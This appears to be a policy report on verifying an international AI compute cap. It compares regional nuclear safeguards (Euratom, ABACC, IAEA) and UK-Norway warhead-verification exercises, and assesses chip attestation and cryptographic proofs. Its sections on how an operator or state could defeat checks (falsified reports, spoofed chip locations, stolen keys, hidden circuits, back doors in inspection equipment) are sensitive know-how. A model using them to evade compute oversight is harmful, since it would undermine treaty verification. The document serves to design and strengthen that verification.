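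About half of the EU's members have no nuclear power station, and some, such as Malta and Luxembourg, have never had a reactor of any kind. Their governments would struggle to recruit people who could audit a French reprocessing plant, but they do not have to, because the Commission employs the auditors. Nationals of small members can apply for these jobs, but Malta still cannot audit the French plant's accounts itself. It relies on the Commission's staff, as it would rely on a global secretariat, but it can vote on the rules and turn to a court.

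The IAEA inspects the same European plants as Euratom. Until the early 1990s, teams from the two organisations often did the same work side by side. In 1992 they agreed on a "New Partnership Approach", under which one inspector could do a job for both. They also began to share more instruments, laboratories and training. Each organisation still evaluates the results separately.

ABACC and the IAEA divide the work in a similar way under an agreement with Brazil and Argentina that took effect in 1994. They coordinate their inspections to avoid duplication, and ABACC owns 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries' nuclear plants.

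### Which arrangement helps a state without experts?

ABACC works because each partner can supply about 50 people who understand the other's plants. Two states without AI specialists would send each other inspectors who could count chips but not challenge what an activity log recorded. If only one state had specialists, it would learn far more about its neighbour than the neighbour could learn about it, and the state without them might reasonably refuse to take part.

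The two ABACC directors whom Dunlap interviewed gave three conditions for founding an agency like theirs: compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and willingness to accept strict inspections. Dunlap therefore thinks the model is unlikely to succeed between rivals when only one has nuclear weapons. He considers India and Pakistan a more plausible pair because both have nuclear weapons.

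Euratom suits states without experts better than ABACC does, since a member can contribute money and legal authority and leave the inspecting to shared staff. But it requires much larger political concessions, because members have to let foreign officials enter their companies' premises and accept a court that can overrule them. European states had already begun sharing such authority over coal and steel in 1952, and few other regions have tried anything similar.

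ABACC and Euratom inspect only their own members. Malta gets assurance about French power stations because France belongs to Euratom. Two countries with no AI chips would learn nothing about training runs in the United States or China by inspecting each other. A regional agency would therefore be most useful to host states, which need to show others that nobody on their territory is breaking the cap. The delegate's country, which has no large data centres, would gain little from an agency of its own, but it would gain if it could trust its neighbours' agency.

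### Are such states inspecting themselves?

The Soviet Union objected in the 1960s that Euratom's members, which included West Germany, would be inspecting themselves. Moscow feared a German bomb and did not want to depend on West Germany's allies to detect one. A case in 1968 showed that it had reason to worry. That November, a ship left Antwerp for Genoa with about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate and never delivered it. The cargo probably went to Israel. Euratom's accounting showed that the uranium had not arrived, but the officials and governments who knew kept quiet, and the public did not learn of the loss until 1977.

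Euratom's members without nuclear weapons also accepted IAEA safeguards, under an agreement that took effect in 1977. The IAEA may use Euratom's findings, but it must also make independent measurements and observations. ABACC raises similar doubts about independence, because its inspectors come from the industry they inspect. Sending them across the border removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although both industries might still prefer to avoid trouble. ABACC found no sign of a violation in 2015 or in 2024, which could reflect either compliance or lenient inspections. Outsiders can have more confidence in this record because the IAEA takes part in the inspections and reaches its own conclusion.

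Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, argues that the IAEA relies too little on regional systems. He calculates that the states in Euratom and ABACC account for about 37% of the agency's spending on safeguards, even though they have their own inspectors. In 1999 a group of experts suggested ways to take regional systems into account in planning and evaluation, but he says the IAEA's secretariat never adopted them. Marzo was ABACC's secretary in 2024, so he has a stake in the question, and much of the 37% reflects how many nuclear plants these countries have. But his proposal is sensible. The IAEA could check a sample of regional findings, as an auditor does with a company's accounts.

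Suppose a regional AI agency reports on 200 data centres and has falsified ten of the reports. If a global body repeated 40 of the inspections, chosen at random, it would have a 90% chance of reaching at least one of the ten. If only one report were false, the chance would be 20%. Sampling would therefore probably expose an agency that falsified many reports, but probably not one that covered up a single site, and one large site is enough to break a compute cap. The global body would do better to inspect every site that could exceed the cap within a few months, and to sample the rest. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that some researchers want an international institution to certify national AI regulators. The same institution could certify regional ones.

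Undeclared sites are harder to check. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access for finding them. Brazil and Argentina declined to adopt it for more than 25 years. In 2011 the main nuclear exporters agreed to temporarily accept a regional accounting arrangement in place of the Protocol when selling enrichment technology. Critics could fairly say that ABACC had helped its members avoid tougher inspections. An AI treaty could prevent this by giving the global body the same right to search for hidden chips in every region, whether or not the region has its own inspectors.

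### The European Commission as an AI inspectorate

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the cap in the delegate's case. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must also keep documentation that includes the compute used, the training time and the energy consumed.

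When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the source code and appoint independent experts, so it does not need every specialist on its own staff. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Small member states benefit much as they do under Euratom, because the Commission questions the developer on behalf of all 27 countries.

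The Act reaches outside the EU, whereas Euratom's inspectors have no authority over a reactor in Texas. An American company that sells a model in Europe has to document the model's training wherever it took place, so the Commission may learn about frontier training runs even though few of them happen in the EU. These declarations would give treaty members a useful second source to compare with what the United States reported.

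However, the Act was designed to make products safe, and a government that wanted to break a treaty could avoid it, because it does not apply to models that a developer never puts on the European market or to systems for purely military use. Its rules on general-purpose models do not let the Commission enter sites the way Euratom inspectors can enter plants, and they do not set up a register of chips. If a company declared 9 × 10^25 FLOP for a training run that used twice as much, the Commission would have to find the error from documents and the model itself.

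To give the Commission a role in AI like the one it has under Euratom, the EU would have to impose a duty to account for chips and allow the Commission to enter data centres, read their meters and share the results with a treaty body. European governments could apply these rules only to data centres on their own territory, and American companies might respond to heavier demands by keeping some models out of Europe.

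### Malaysia and Singapore as a pair

Southeast Asia has many data centres but no regional institution with powers like the Commission's. ASEAN, the region's association of states, works by consensus and has no court that can order a company to admit inspectors. Two or more neighbours could start with an arrangement closer to ABACC. The idea that Malaysia and Singapore could use this model is inferred from the nuclear case, but several features of the two countries make it plausible.

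A shared register would help most with chips that cross the border. Every shipment that leaves Singapore for Malaysia should soon appear in it as a receipt in Malaysia. If 1,000 servers leave and 900 arrive, officials can ask within weeks where the other 100 went. At present each government holds only part of that record. In the case of the cloud company Megaspeed, a register might not have exposed a determined smuggler, who could report false serial numbers or ship empty boxes, but inspectors in both countries could have checked the entries against the servers in the racks.

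The staffing looks manageable. ABACC used 543 inspector-days in 2024, or about seven per facility. The same effort at Malaysia's 117 approved data centres would take about 850 inspector-days, or the work of four full-time people. Sending three people to each site for two weeks would take 16 full-time people. Four is probably too few, since many of ABACC's facilities are small laboratories and ABACC uses cameras for part of its work. But even 16 people would be a modest burden for two governments.

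Finding suitable inspectors would be harder. ABACC can borrow engineers from the nuclear industry because Brazilian and Argentine plants seldom compete for the same customers, whereas data centres in Johor and Singapore often do. An operator would object to an inspector from a rival company seeing how many of its racks were empty. The agency could instead recruit from universities, electricity companies and retired staff. Singapore also has far more AI specialists than Malaysia, so it would probably have to train some of Malaysia's inspectors before the exchange became equal.

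Both governments would also have a commercial incentive to find no violations. They would do better to bring in Thailand and Indonesia early, before customers moved there to avoid inspection. The inspectors would still have trouble identifying remote users of the chips. Marzo's conditions for a credible regional system include independence from governments and procedures compatible with the IAEA's. A Southeast Asian agency would need both before officials in Washington accepted its findings about Chinese companies, or officials in Beijing accepted its findings about American ones.

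Neighbours who found mutual inspection too ambitious could begin with a shared computing centre. Harack and colleagues judge that agreements to pool AI resources can already be verified, because the members of a joint institution can normally see enough to know that nobody is misusing it. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community as an example of states sharing something close to their core interests. Its six founders later created Euratom.

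### The United States and China as a pair

The United States and China have the skill to meet ABACC's first condition better than any other two countries. Each has engineers who could read the other's logs, and each could build its own power meters. Shih, Song and colleagues have examined verification between these two countries. Harack and colleagues point out that some agreements require each state to prove its own compliance while checking the other's. They propose a neutral data centre, which would give the two states a permanent place to do both.

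The two countries lack the confidence that Brazil and Argentina had built up before 1991. A closer precedent is START, the series of treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, reduced their nuclear weapons. According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, the first treaty let each side inspect the other at short notice. At certain sites, inspectors stayed around the clock and examined every vehicle large enough to hold a banned item. A special US agency trained the American inspectors and escorted the Russian ones. Inspectors could work without much trust because they had precise rights and both sides wanted the information.

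But US-Russian nuclear inspections depended on the two countries' wider relationship. They paused inspections during the pandemic, while ABACC carried out 114 in 2020. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. A dispute over Taiwan could similarly interrupt AI inspections between the United States and China, and after a few months neither government could be sure what the other had trained.

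Other states would also learn little. The commission that settled disputes under the first START treaty met in private and shared its decisions only with the two governments. ABACC, by contrast, publishes its numbers every year and works with the IAEA. The United States and China might refuse to give a global body their power records or logs, but they could publish how many inspections each carried out, which sites they covered and which questions remained open.

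If China were the accused government in the delegate's case and American inspectors had cleared the data centre, she would have good evidence of compliance, because the United States would gain from exposing a violation. But if the two governments told the board that they had settled the matter privately, she could not tell whether China had given an innocent explanation or whether each had agreed to overlook a breach by the other.

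## Does teaching states to verify also teach them to build?

Someone who can tell that a training log is false knows how training works, and could use that knowledge to train a model. A frontier state might therefore object to an agreement that trains foreign inspectors or lets them into its data centres. Inspectors could learn secrets from the party they inspect, for instance by reading a company's training code. They could also take skills from a training course back to their own country, even if they never enter a sensitive site. A host can protect its secrets with screens and sealed instruments, but a government can limit the spread of skills only by choosing what to teach.

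Cohen and Levinthal's theory suggests that the two flows reinforce each other, because people take in more when they already know something about the subject. The inspectors who are best at verifying are therefore also the hardest to keep secrets from. A customs officer who glimpses a page of training settings will probably learn nothing from it, while an engineer who has trained models may remember the one unusual value.

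### Norway and Britain practise on a mock bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states with nuclear weapons to help others make them, and forbids the others to seek or accept such help. If a Norwegian inspector learned a warhead's design while checking that Britain had dismantled it, both governments could be in breach. In 2007 the two countries began to study how Norwegians could legally take part in such an inspection. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010), no state with nuclear weapons had worked on this before with a state that had none. The Norwegians came from four laboratories, including the seismologists of NORSAR, and many of the British came from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads.

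Britain and Norway invented two countries for their main exercise in June 2009. Torland had promised to dismantle its last ten nuclear bombs, and Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, would verify the dismantling of one. Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania, so no Norwegian had to ask questions about a British warhead. Radioactive cobalt-60 stood in for the plutonium. The planners designed Torland's weapons laboratory from generic rooms that any such site might have.

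Torland's staff used managed access to control what the inspectors saw. They took away phones and watches, covered equipment with shrouds and marked some areas off limits. They handed out numbered notepads and read the notes before the inspectors left. They took every measurement themselves while the inspectors watched. In return, the inspectors had an office in a low-security area where they could use their own computers. They also made the seals hard to copy by adding glitter set in glue, then photographed the random pattern so that they could check later that nobody had swapped a seal.

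To check the contents of a closed container, the two countries built an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and reveals only whether it passes a test. Theirs worked in four steps:

1. A detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container.
2. An electronic unit compared them with the energies expected from the declared material.
3. A green light showed that enough of the material was present, and a red light that it was not.
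4. The unit deleted the measurements.

A light is easy to fake, so both countries had to trust the box. They designed it together from ordinary commercial components. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module with a spare, then take the original apart to look for changes.

The light turned green all four times the inspectors used the device. They reported high confidence that they had followed the same object throughout the process, and Torland was satisfied that its secrets were safe. But none of their methods could prove that the object had been a bomb, which the two governments call the initialization problem. The governments concluded that a state without nuclear weapons could help track a warhead, but were unsure what it could contribute to identifying one. The secrecy measures also had gaps. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff, and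 some could have taken measurements unsupervised.

A stricter exercise in December 2010 went worse. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes how Norwegians inspected a real Atomic Weapons Establishment site, in an area not used for dismantling warheads. The hosts, instructed to put security first, gave the inspectors no building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. The Norwegians could not work out how someone might smuggle material out or whether the seals were adequate, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy.

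The device kept improving. In 2012 the two countries tested it in Scotland on plutonium samples of several hundred grams. It now checked whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium exceeded an agreed threshold, without displaying the ratio. The threshold has to be fixed. If inspectors could change it, each answer could halve the range in which the true ratio lay, and ten well-chosen thresholds would narrow that range about a thousandfold.

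Norway and the United Kingdom say they never discussed or used information that could help anyone make a weapon. Outsiders cannot verify this, but it is plausible, because physics references list the gamma-ray energies of plutonium, and building the detector required no knowledge of how a warhead is put together.

### A partnership of 30 countries

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification has extended this work to many more states. The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation, launched it in December 2014. Its 30 member countries include Jordan, Nigeria and the Philippines (Switzerland and the United States, *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, 2024). China and Russia attended its first phase as observers (Hiroshima for Peace, *Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions*).

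In April 2022 the partnership held an exercise called NuDiVe at a research centre in Jülich, Germany. Experts from 11 countries simulated the dismantling of one warhead, using a radioactive source that mimicked about 50 grams of plutonium. An American instrument recorded the warhead's radiation pattern at the start and later confirmed that the object was the same, without showing the pattern to the inspectors. The inspectors had to wear protective suits so that they could not carry radioactive particles away, by accident or on purpose. They used hashes, the digital fingerprints that Shavit proposed for AI training, to check that nobody had altered the photographs the hosts sent out of the secure area.

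The partnership believes that states could jointly monitor the dismantling of warheads while protecting weapons secrets. Its members were judging their own work, and the exercises used harmless substitutes, so no determined spy has tested the secrecy measures on a real warhead. European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024) lists building expertise in many countries among the partnership's achievements. That expertise covers seals, cameras, radiation detectors and negotiation, and someone who mastered all of it would still be very far from being able to design a bomb.

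For AI, it would be harder to find an equally harmless substitute to practise on. Handling cobalt doesn't teach anyone to build a warhead, but small language models are trained in much the same way as large ones. Inspectors could practise on a small public model without seeing any company's secrets, but they would still learn how to train models.

### What each AI inspection task reveals

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) judge verification research to be one of the less risky subjects for rivals to work on together. Their main reason is that verification mostly confirms claims already made. For example, checking whether a company trained its model on a dataset that both sides already have would reveal much less than finding out what data it used. They also think methods for confirming how much compute a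 training run used are unlikely to help anyone build better models.

But inspectors can notice things they did not come to check. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a visit to count chips might also expose a site's security systems or weaknesses in its hardware. The table ranks the main inspection tasks roughly by how much the training for them would teach someone about building models. The ranking is an inference from what each task involves.

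| Task | Secrets an inspector might see | What the training teaches about building models |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips, watch gates | Size of the site, types of chip, security arrangements | Almost nothing |
| Measure power | When the site trains models and for how long | Little beyond the rhythm of a training run |
| Look for tampering inside chips | Hardware designs and their weaknesses | Little about models, but something about defeating security features |
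| Check network connections | How the chips are linked, where the bottlenecks are | Some of the engineering of large clusters |
| Examine logs and utilisation figures | Timing, size, efficiency and failures of training runs | How engineers plan and manage large runs |
| Review training code and data recipes | Most of what a competitor would want | A great deal |

A data recipe specifies which material a model learns from, in what proportions and in what order. A developer may have tried many recipes before finding a good one, and anyone who reads that one could skip the failed experiments. Re-running part of a training run belongs in the last row if inspectors can read the code and data, but much higher up if they only see whether the results match.

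The knowledge that the delegate in the earlier case needs is fairly harmless. To question the secretariat's estimate, her adviser has to know that 60% utilisation is high, but not how to achieve it. An instructor could teach this from published examples. The adviser would also need to know about number formats, which chip makers describe in their product documents.

Some of this training could help a state cheat, even if it does not help the state build better models, because a government that knows what a power meter detects can also work out what it misses. Researchers have already revealed some of this by publishing their tests, and keeping the rest secret would make it harder for other states to judge whether the meters work.

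### Would trained inspectors spread AI capability?

Training will meaningfully spread AI capability only if four conditions hold. The training must include knowledge that helps people build advanced models. The state must have no easier way to get that knowledge. Lack of knowledge must be holding the state back more than lack of chips. And the trainees must go on to build models or teach others who do.

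Training for the tasks in the last two rows of the table includes knowledge useful for building AI. This is partly true of training for work on networks and mostly false of the rest. A state could train people to count chips, guard gates and read meters without learning much about AI. The risk of teaching states to build AI is therefore a reason to be careful about code review, but not to exclude states from inspections altogether.

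A government that only wants to use a capable model has little need to learn from inspections, because anyone can download and run open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models trail the best closed ones by about four months. By the end of a one-year course, open-weight models would probably have overtaken the closed models that were leading when it began.

However, companies that release a model's weights do not usually release the full training code and data recipe. A state can use the weights to run and adapt the model but not to learn how to make the next one, so inspectors who read a frontier developer's code could still bring home valuable knowledge. That knowledge would be worth more if companies stopped releasing weights or a treaty restricted releases.

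Whether knowledge is scarcer than chips depends on the state. A government with 1,000 H100s mainly lacks chips. At 40% utilisation, it would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations. If a stolen training recipe cut the compute required by a factor of ten, it could match the result in about 290 days, but the leading models would have improved by then. A host state that controlled 50,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 58 days, so a few experienced engineers might make a large difference there.

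A compute cap would make knowledge of training methods more valuable. If every developer has to stop at 10^26 FLOP, the one with the best methods gets the best model, and a method that halves the compute required is worth as much as doubling the cap. Frontier states would therefore have more reason to protect their methods under such a treaty than they do today.

**Trained inspectors may go on to build AI.** No AI treaty has inspectors yet, so there is no record of where they go afterwards. Some would surely move to developers, which already compete for the same specialists. ABACC's inspectors never leave the nuclear industry. But a national unit might have only a few people who can read training logs, and many of them would have learned how at a developer. Making inspectors wait before joining a developer would delay the loss of recent secrets, but it would also make the job less attractive.

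The argument is therefore strongest for a state with many chips, few specialists, and inspectors who can read a frontier developer's current code. The delegate's country has no large data centres, so it does not fit that description. Some governments would also welcome a wider spread of AI skills. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that verification could make it easier to share AI technology and distribute its benefits more fairly. A developing country asked to accept limits on AI might reasonably want training in return.

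### Keeping secrets from capable inspectors

Much of Torland's routine would work in a data centre. The operator could switch off or cover screens, escort the inspectors and attach the power meters while they watched. The inspectors could choose which racks to check and put their own seals on the doors. This should be enough for counting chips and reading meters. The operator would need enough escorts and would have to consider what the inspectors could learn by combining answers that are harmless on their own. The December 2010 exercise also suggests that both sides should agree on the details in advance, because a cautious host will probably refuse most requests left to the day of the visit.

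Managed access is much less useful for code review, because a reviewer has to read the code. The parties could instead run the check in a jointly guarded neutral data centre. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also describes confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips. Both sides inspect a program, which then runs on a model and a set of tests that stay private, and each side learns only the result. The Board warns that some governments could probably break this protection. Cryptographic proofs could, in principle, show that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

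With all these methods, as with the green light on the British-Norwegian device, someone still has to make sure that the result can be trusted. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a state could hide a back door in jointly developed equipment and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

States without AI developers could contribute a lot to checking the hardware and software of inspection devices. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend this as a subject that states with and without nuclear weapons can safely study together. For AI, the work would mostly require specialists in electronics and computer security. They could test a power meter or a sealed computer thoroughly without seeing a data recipe, although they would learn about the device's weaknesses.

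### When more assurance means more exposure

The War on the Rocks article doubts that better technology can remove the conflict between checking and secrecy. It considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint secretariat check the records. Its central claim is that solving one verification problem can make another worse:

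- To be more certain that the other side complies, a government asks for more data.
- The extra data reveal more about the other side's companies and military, so the other side restricts them.
- The restrictions leave some doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand still more data.
- Better AI makes it easier to detect violations, but also to extract secrets from the same data.

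The problem is worst where allowed and forbidden activities happen in the same building. A missile silo has one obvious purpose, while a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The article places data centres in between. They are large and easy to recognise, but the same chips may serve customers, train models and analyse intelligence. An inspector who checks whether a training run stayed below the cap could also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power for a military project.

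The article proposes "filterability" as a remedy. The monitoring system would have to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state would have to be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The article acknowledges that whether this can work against a government's best specialists is a conjecture.

The British-Norwegian exercises give this argument some support. In 2010, when the hosts put secrecy first, the inspectors could not do their job. In 2009 both sides got what they wanted, but Torland had no real bomb to hide, so it risked nothing by being generous. Still, more assurance does not always require more exposure. With a better detector in the information barrier, or a more thorough check of the barrier's components, inspectors could trust the green light more without learning anything else about the plutonium. The argument applies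 best to logs, network traffic and other detailed records, where the evidence of compliance is mixed with other information.

It also becomes stronger as more states receive the data. Suppose each government holding the records has a 1% chance per year of losing them to a spy or a careless official. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 2% with two governments and about 84% with 180. The 1% figure is only an illustration, but frontier states would probably make a similar calculation and send most members a short verdict instead of the records. The delegate's country could then train an excellent engineer and still have nothing for him to analyse. It would do better to negotiate early for a place on the team that tests the instruments, or for the right to send him to the neutral data centre to watch the check.

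## Can self-reporting chips and cryptographic proofs replace national expertise?

If frontier states send other members only a short verdict, those members need a way to tell whether it is true, and two technologies might provide one. A chip could sign a report of its own location and work, or a data centre's operator could produce a mathematical proof of what the chips computed, which any computer could check in seconds. The delegate's government could then do the check on a laptop, without needing a laboratory, and would get the same answer as Washington or Beijing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sees another advantage in verification hardware, since it doesn't rely on an auditor's capacity to oversee ever more AI systems.

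### How a chip attests to its location

Attestation relies on a pair of numbers called keys. The secret key stays in the chip and produces digital signatures. The public key lets anyone check a signature but not forge one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that Nvidia's H100 already has most of the necessary parts. A full exchange would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
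2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware (the built-in control software) carries the manufacturer's signature, and computes a hash of the software it loads.
3. The recipient sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The chip signs a message containing that number and the hash.
5. The recipient checks the signature with the public key and compares the hash with a list of approved software.

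*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a standard that separates the verifier, who examines a chip's report, from the relying party, who acts on the result. A small state could do the verifier's job on a laptop, but it would need a list of approved software that someone else had compiled.

To check the chip's location, servers at known places time its reply. Signals have a maximum speed, so the time sets a maximum distance:

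maximum distance = ½ × response time × signal speed

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 km per second, so a reply after one millisecond puts the chip within about 100 km of the server that contacted it. That could show that the chip was not in China, but not whether it was in Singapore or across the border in Johor. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a slow reply does not show that the chip is far away, because the operator can add a delay.

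Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method covers only installed and connected chips, so it would miss chips diverted on the way to the data centre. An operator might also use private fibre links to make a chip appear closer than it is, if the recipient's estimate assumes ordinary internet routes. Scher and Thiergart regard theft of the secret key as the main security problem, because a thief could sign for the chip from another computer.

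Location checks are coming into commercial use. In March the US semiconductor industry's association called mandatory tracking potentially infeasible, but Nvidia representatives privately told a congressman they could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). At the end of November Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). A bill that would require chipmakers to track advanced chips is likely to become law as part of the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

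These reports are meant for American officials. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and will let Nvidia verify their identity and location during US Commerce Department inspections. Malaysia's government might have to ask the US government where the chips in Malaysia are.

Reports about what a chip computes are much less advanced. The H100 has counters that record its operations, but Ansari notes that firmware can access them and that their designers meant them to find faults, not to resist cheating. The chip's protected mode would let an operator prove what software it ran, but this mode works on a single GPU, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

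### What a cryptographic proof establishes

A cryptographic proof does not depend on the chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how an operator can prove that a computation followed a stated description without revealing the model or the data. The operator first rewrites the computation as a very long list of equations between whole numbers. It then publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights that prevents it from changing them later. The checker sends random challenges, and if the equations do not hold, the operator has only a negligible chance of answering them all correctly.

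Much of a language model's computation is adding up products, and a method called sumcheck makes such sums easy to check. Checking a sum of about a billion terms (2^30) takes 30 short rounds. In each round, the operator supplies a polynomial, a formula such as 3x² + 2x + 1, and the checker tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of this kind can have the same value at no more than two points. If the checker picks from 2^64 possible points, a false polynomial therefore has about a one in 10^19 chance of passing.

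Checking a finished proof takes between milliseconds and a few seconds, so the laptop is enough. Producing the proof takes much more computation. Most of the measurements below come from Xia and colleagues' review. The last row, from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), includes times for only the main operations. A token is a word or part of a word, and parameters are the model's weights.

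| What the operator proves | Size of model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through a text of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes |
| Generation of new text | 124–270 million | About a minute for 86–174 tokens |
| One step of a light form of fine-tuning | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |
| A finished model's score on a text of 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

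The systems ran on different hardware, so the rows are not directly comparable. The overhead of proving inference may be falling quickly. Xia and colleagues list one company's claim to have proved 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single H100, but the claim comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

Training is much harder to prove. If proving the disputed 40-day run took 1,000 times as long as the run, the same 50,000 chips would need 40,000 days, or about 110 years. The factor of 1,000 is only a rough guide, because it comes from fine-tuning that changes a small addition to the model and leaves the rest fixed. The operator could instead prove a random sample of one in 10,000 training steps, which would take about four days, but such a small sample would probably miss the falsified steps if there were only a few.

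### When the proof answers a different question

Liang and colleagues consider the computation needed to prove the full training of a large language model prohibitive, so they prove the finished model's score on a test instead. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, which prevents the developer from preparing a special version for the test. The developer then computes the model's score on those texts and proves that it is correct. Because the proof contains nothing about training, a longer training run does not increase the computation it requires, but the delegate's board could not use it to check whether the run had passed 10^26 FLOP.

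Even a complete proof of training would not show that the operator had trained nothing else. An operator could prove that it had trained its declared model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP while it trained a forbidden one on other chips. The treaty requires that nobody trained a larger model, and Harack and colleagues point out that proving something does not exist is much harder than proving that it does. Somebody would still have to count the chips and account for how their time was used. The proof also applies to a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, which may differ slightly from the one the chips ran.

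A laptop can confirm that such a proof is valid, but the formal statement it proves may not match what the treaty requires. To notice a mismatch, a state needs a cryptographer who can read the statement and someone who knows enough about AI training to compare it with the treaty.

### What the recipient still has to trust

The table lists the main assumptions behind a signed report or a proof. The last column is an inference from the work involved.

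| Assumption | How it could fail | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The factory built an honest chip and protected its key | A hidden circuit signs false reports, or someone copies the keys before delivery | Chip designers with the maker's files, and a laboratory that can take chips apart |
| The firmware measures what it should | A signed update changes the measurements | Security engineers with the source code, again after every update |
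| The register lists every chip | Nobody sends requests to the missing chips | Technicians and customs officers |
| The checking program is correct | It accepts false proofs | Cryptographers, preferably in several separate teams |
| The statement matches the treaty's rule | The operator proves something true but irrelevant | Cryptographers, AI engineers and lawyers |

Technicians who could carry out an ordinary inspection could check only the register, because the other checks are harder than counting chips or reading a power meter. For instance, an H100 has 80 billion transistors, and Ansari describes a proposed security circuit that can check digital signatures with about 40,000. A hostile circuit of that size would use one two-millionth of the chip's transistors, and a state looking for it would need the manufacturer's confidential design for comparison. Accidental flaws in software and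 hardware can be just as hard to find. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's system for protecting programs inside its processors, even though Intel had strong commercial reasons to make it secure.

However, far fewer people would need these skills. Inspectors have to visit every site, whereas one good audit of a chip design would serve all members and all sites that use the chip. Attestation could therefore reduce the total work of verification while making the remaining work more specialised. Many of the people who could do it work for chipmakers or for the intelligence services of large states.

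### Crypto AG

Governments have relied before on equipment they could not examine. For decades, many that could not make good cipher machines bought them from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, from internal intelligence histories, that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018. Crypto AG sold to more than 120 countries, and many received machines with weaknesses that let American and German codebreakers read their messages. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in November 2020 that the Swiss intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993.

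Some customers did become suspicious. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina believed that its machines had exposed its messages to Britain. The company sent a mathematician, who blamed an older voice-scrambling device and assured the Argentines that the main product was unbreakable, and they kept buying it. They would have needed a cryptographer who could find the weakness in the algorithm to reject his explanation. The Soviet Union and China, which had plenty of cryptographers, never bought the machines.

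A state that relied on attestation without chip specialists would be in much the same position as Argentina was. It would probably have one protection that Crypto AG's customers lacked, because the United States and China would both examine any hardware used to verify an agreement between them. But Crypto AG sold secure machines to some governments and weakened ones to others, so a small state would have to confirm that its own equipment was identical to what the great powers had approved. It would also have no protection if those powers agreed to overlook each other's violations.

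Distrust of foreign chips is already a diplomatic problem. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip (Tang, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, 2025). When Nvidia introduced its tracking software that December, it said that its servers could only read data from the chips and that there was no kill switch (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, 2025). Both statements may well be true, but most governments can only take Nvidia's word for them, whereas China can have its own engineers look for evidence against them.

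### How soon the hardware could be ready

In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether verification hardware could work between states. The most optimistic experts thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. The Board also said several countries would have to audit the hardware and software together before anyone could be confident that neither contained a back door.

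In an April 2026 review, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. Physical inspections are possible now, and software that checks a chip's location needs only engineering work. Tamper-resistant counters for a chip's operations, and proofs of training, still require research. Ansari cites an estimate that the counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to install widely. Counting from April 2026, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. A treaty that took effect before then would need human inspectors, even if its members planned to replace some of them later.

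### Open designs and joint tests

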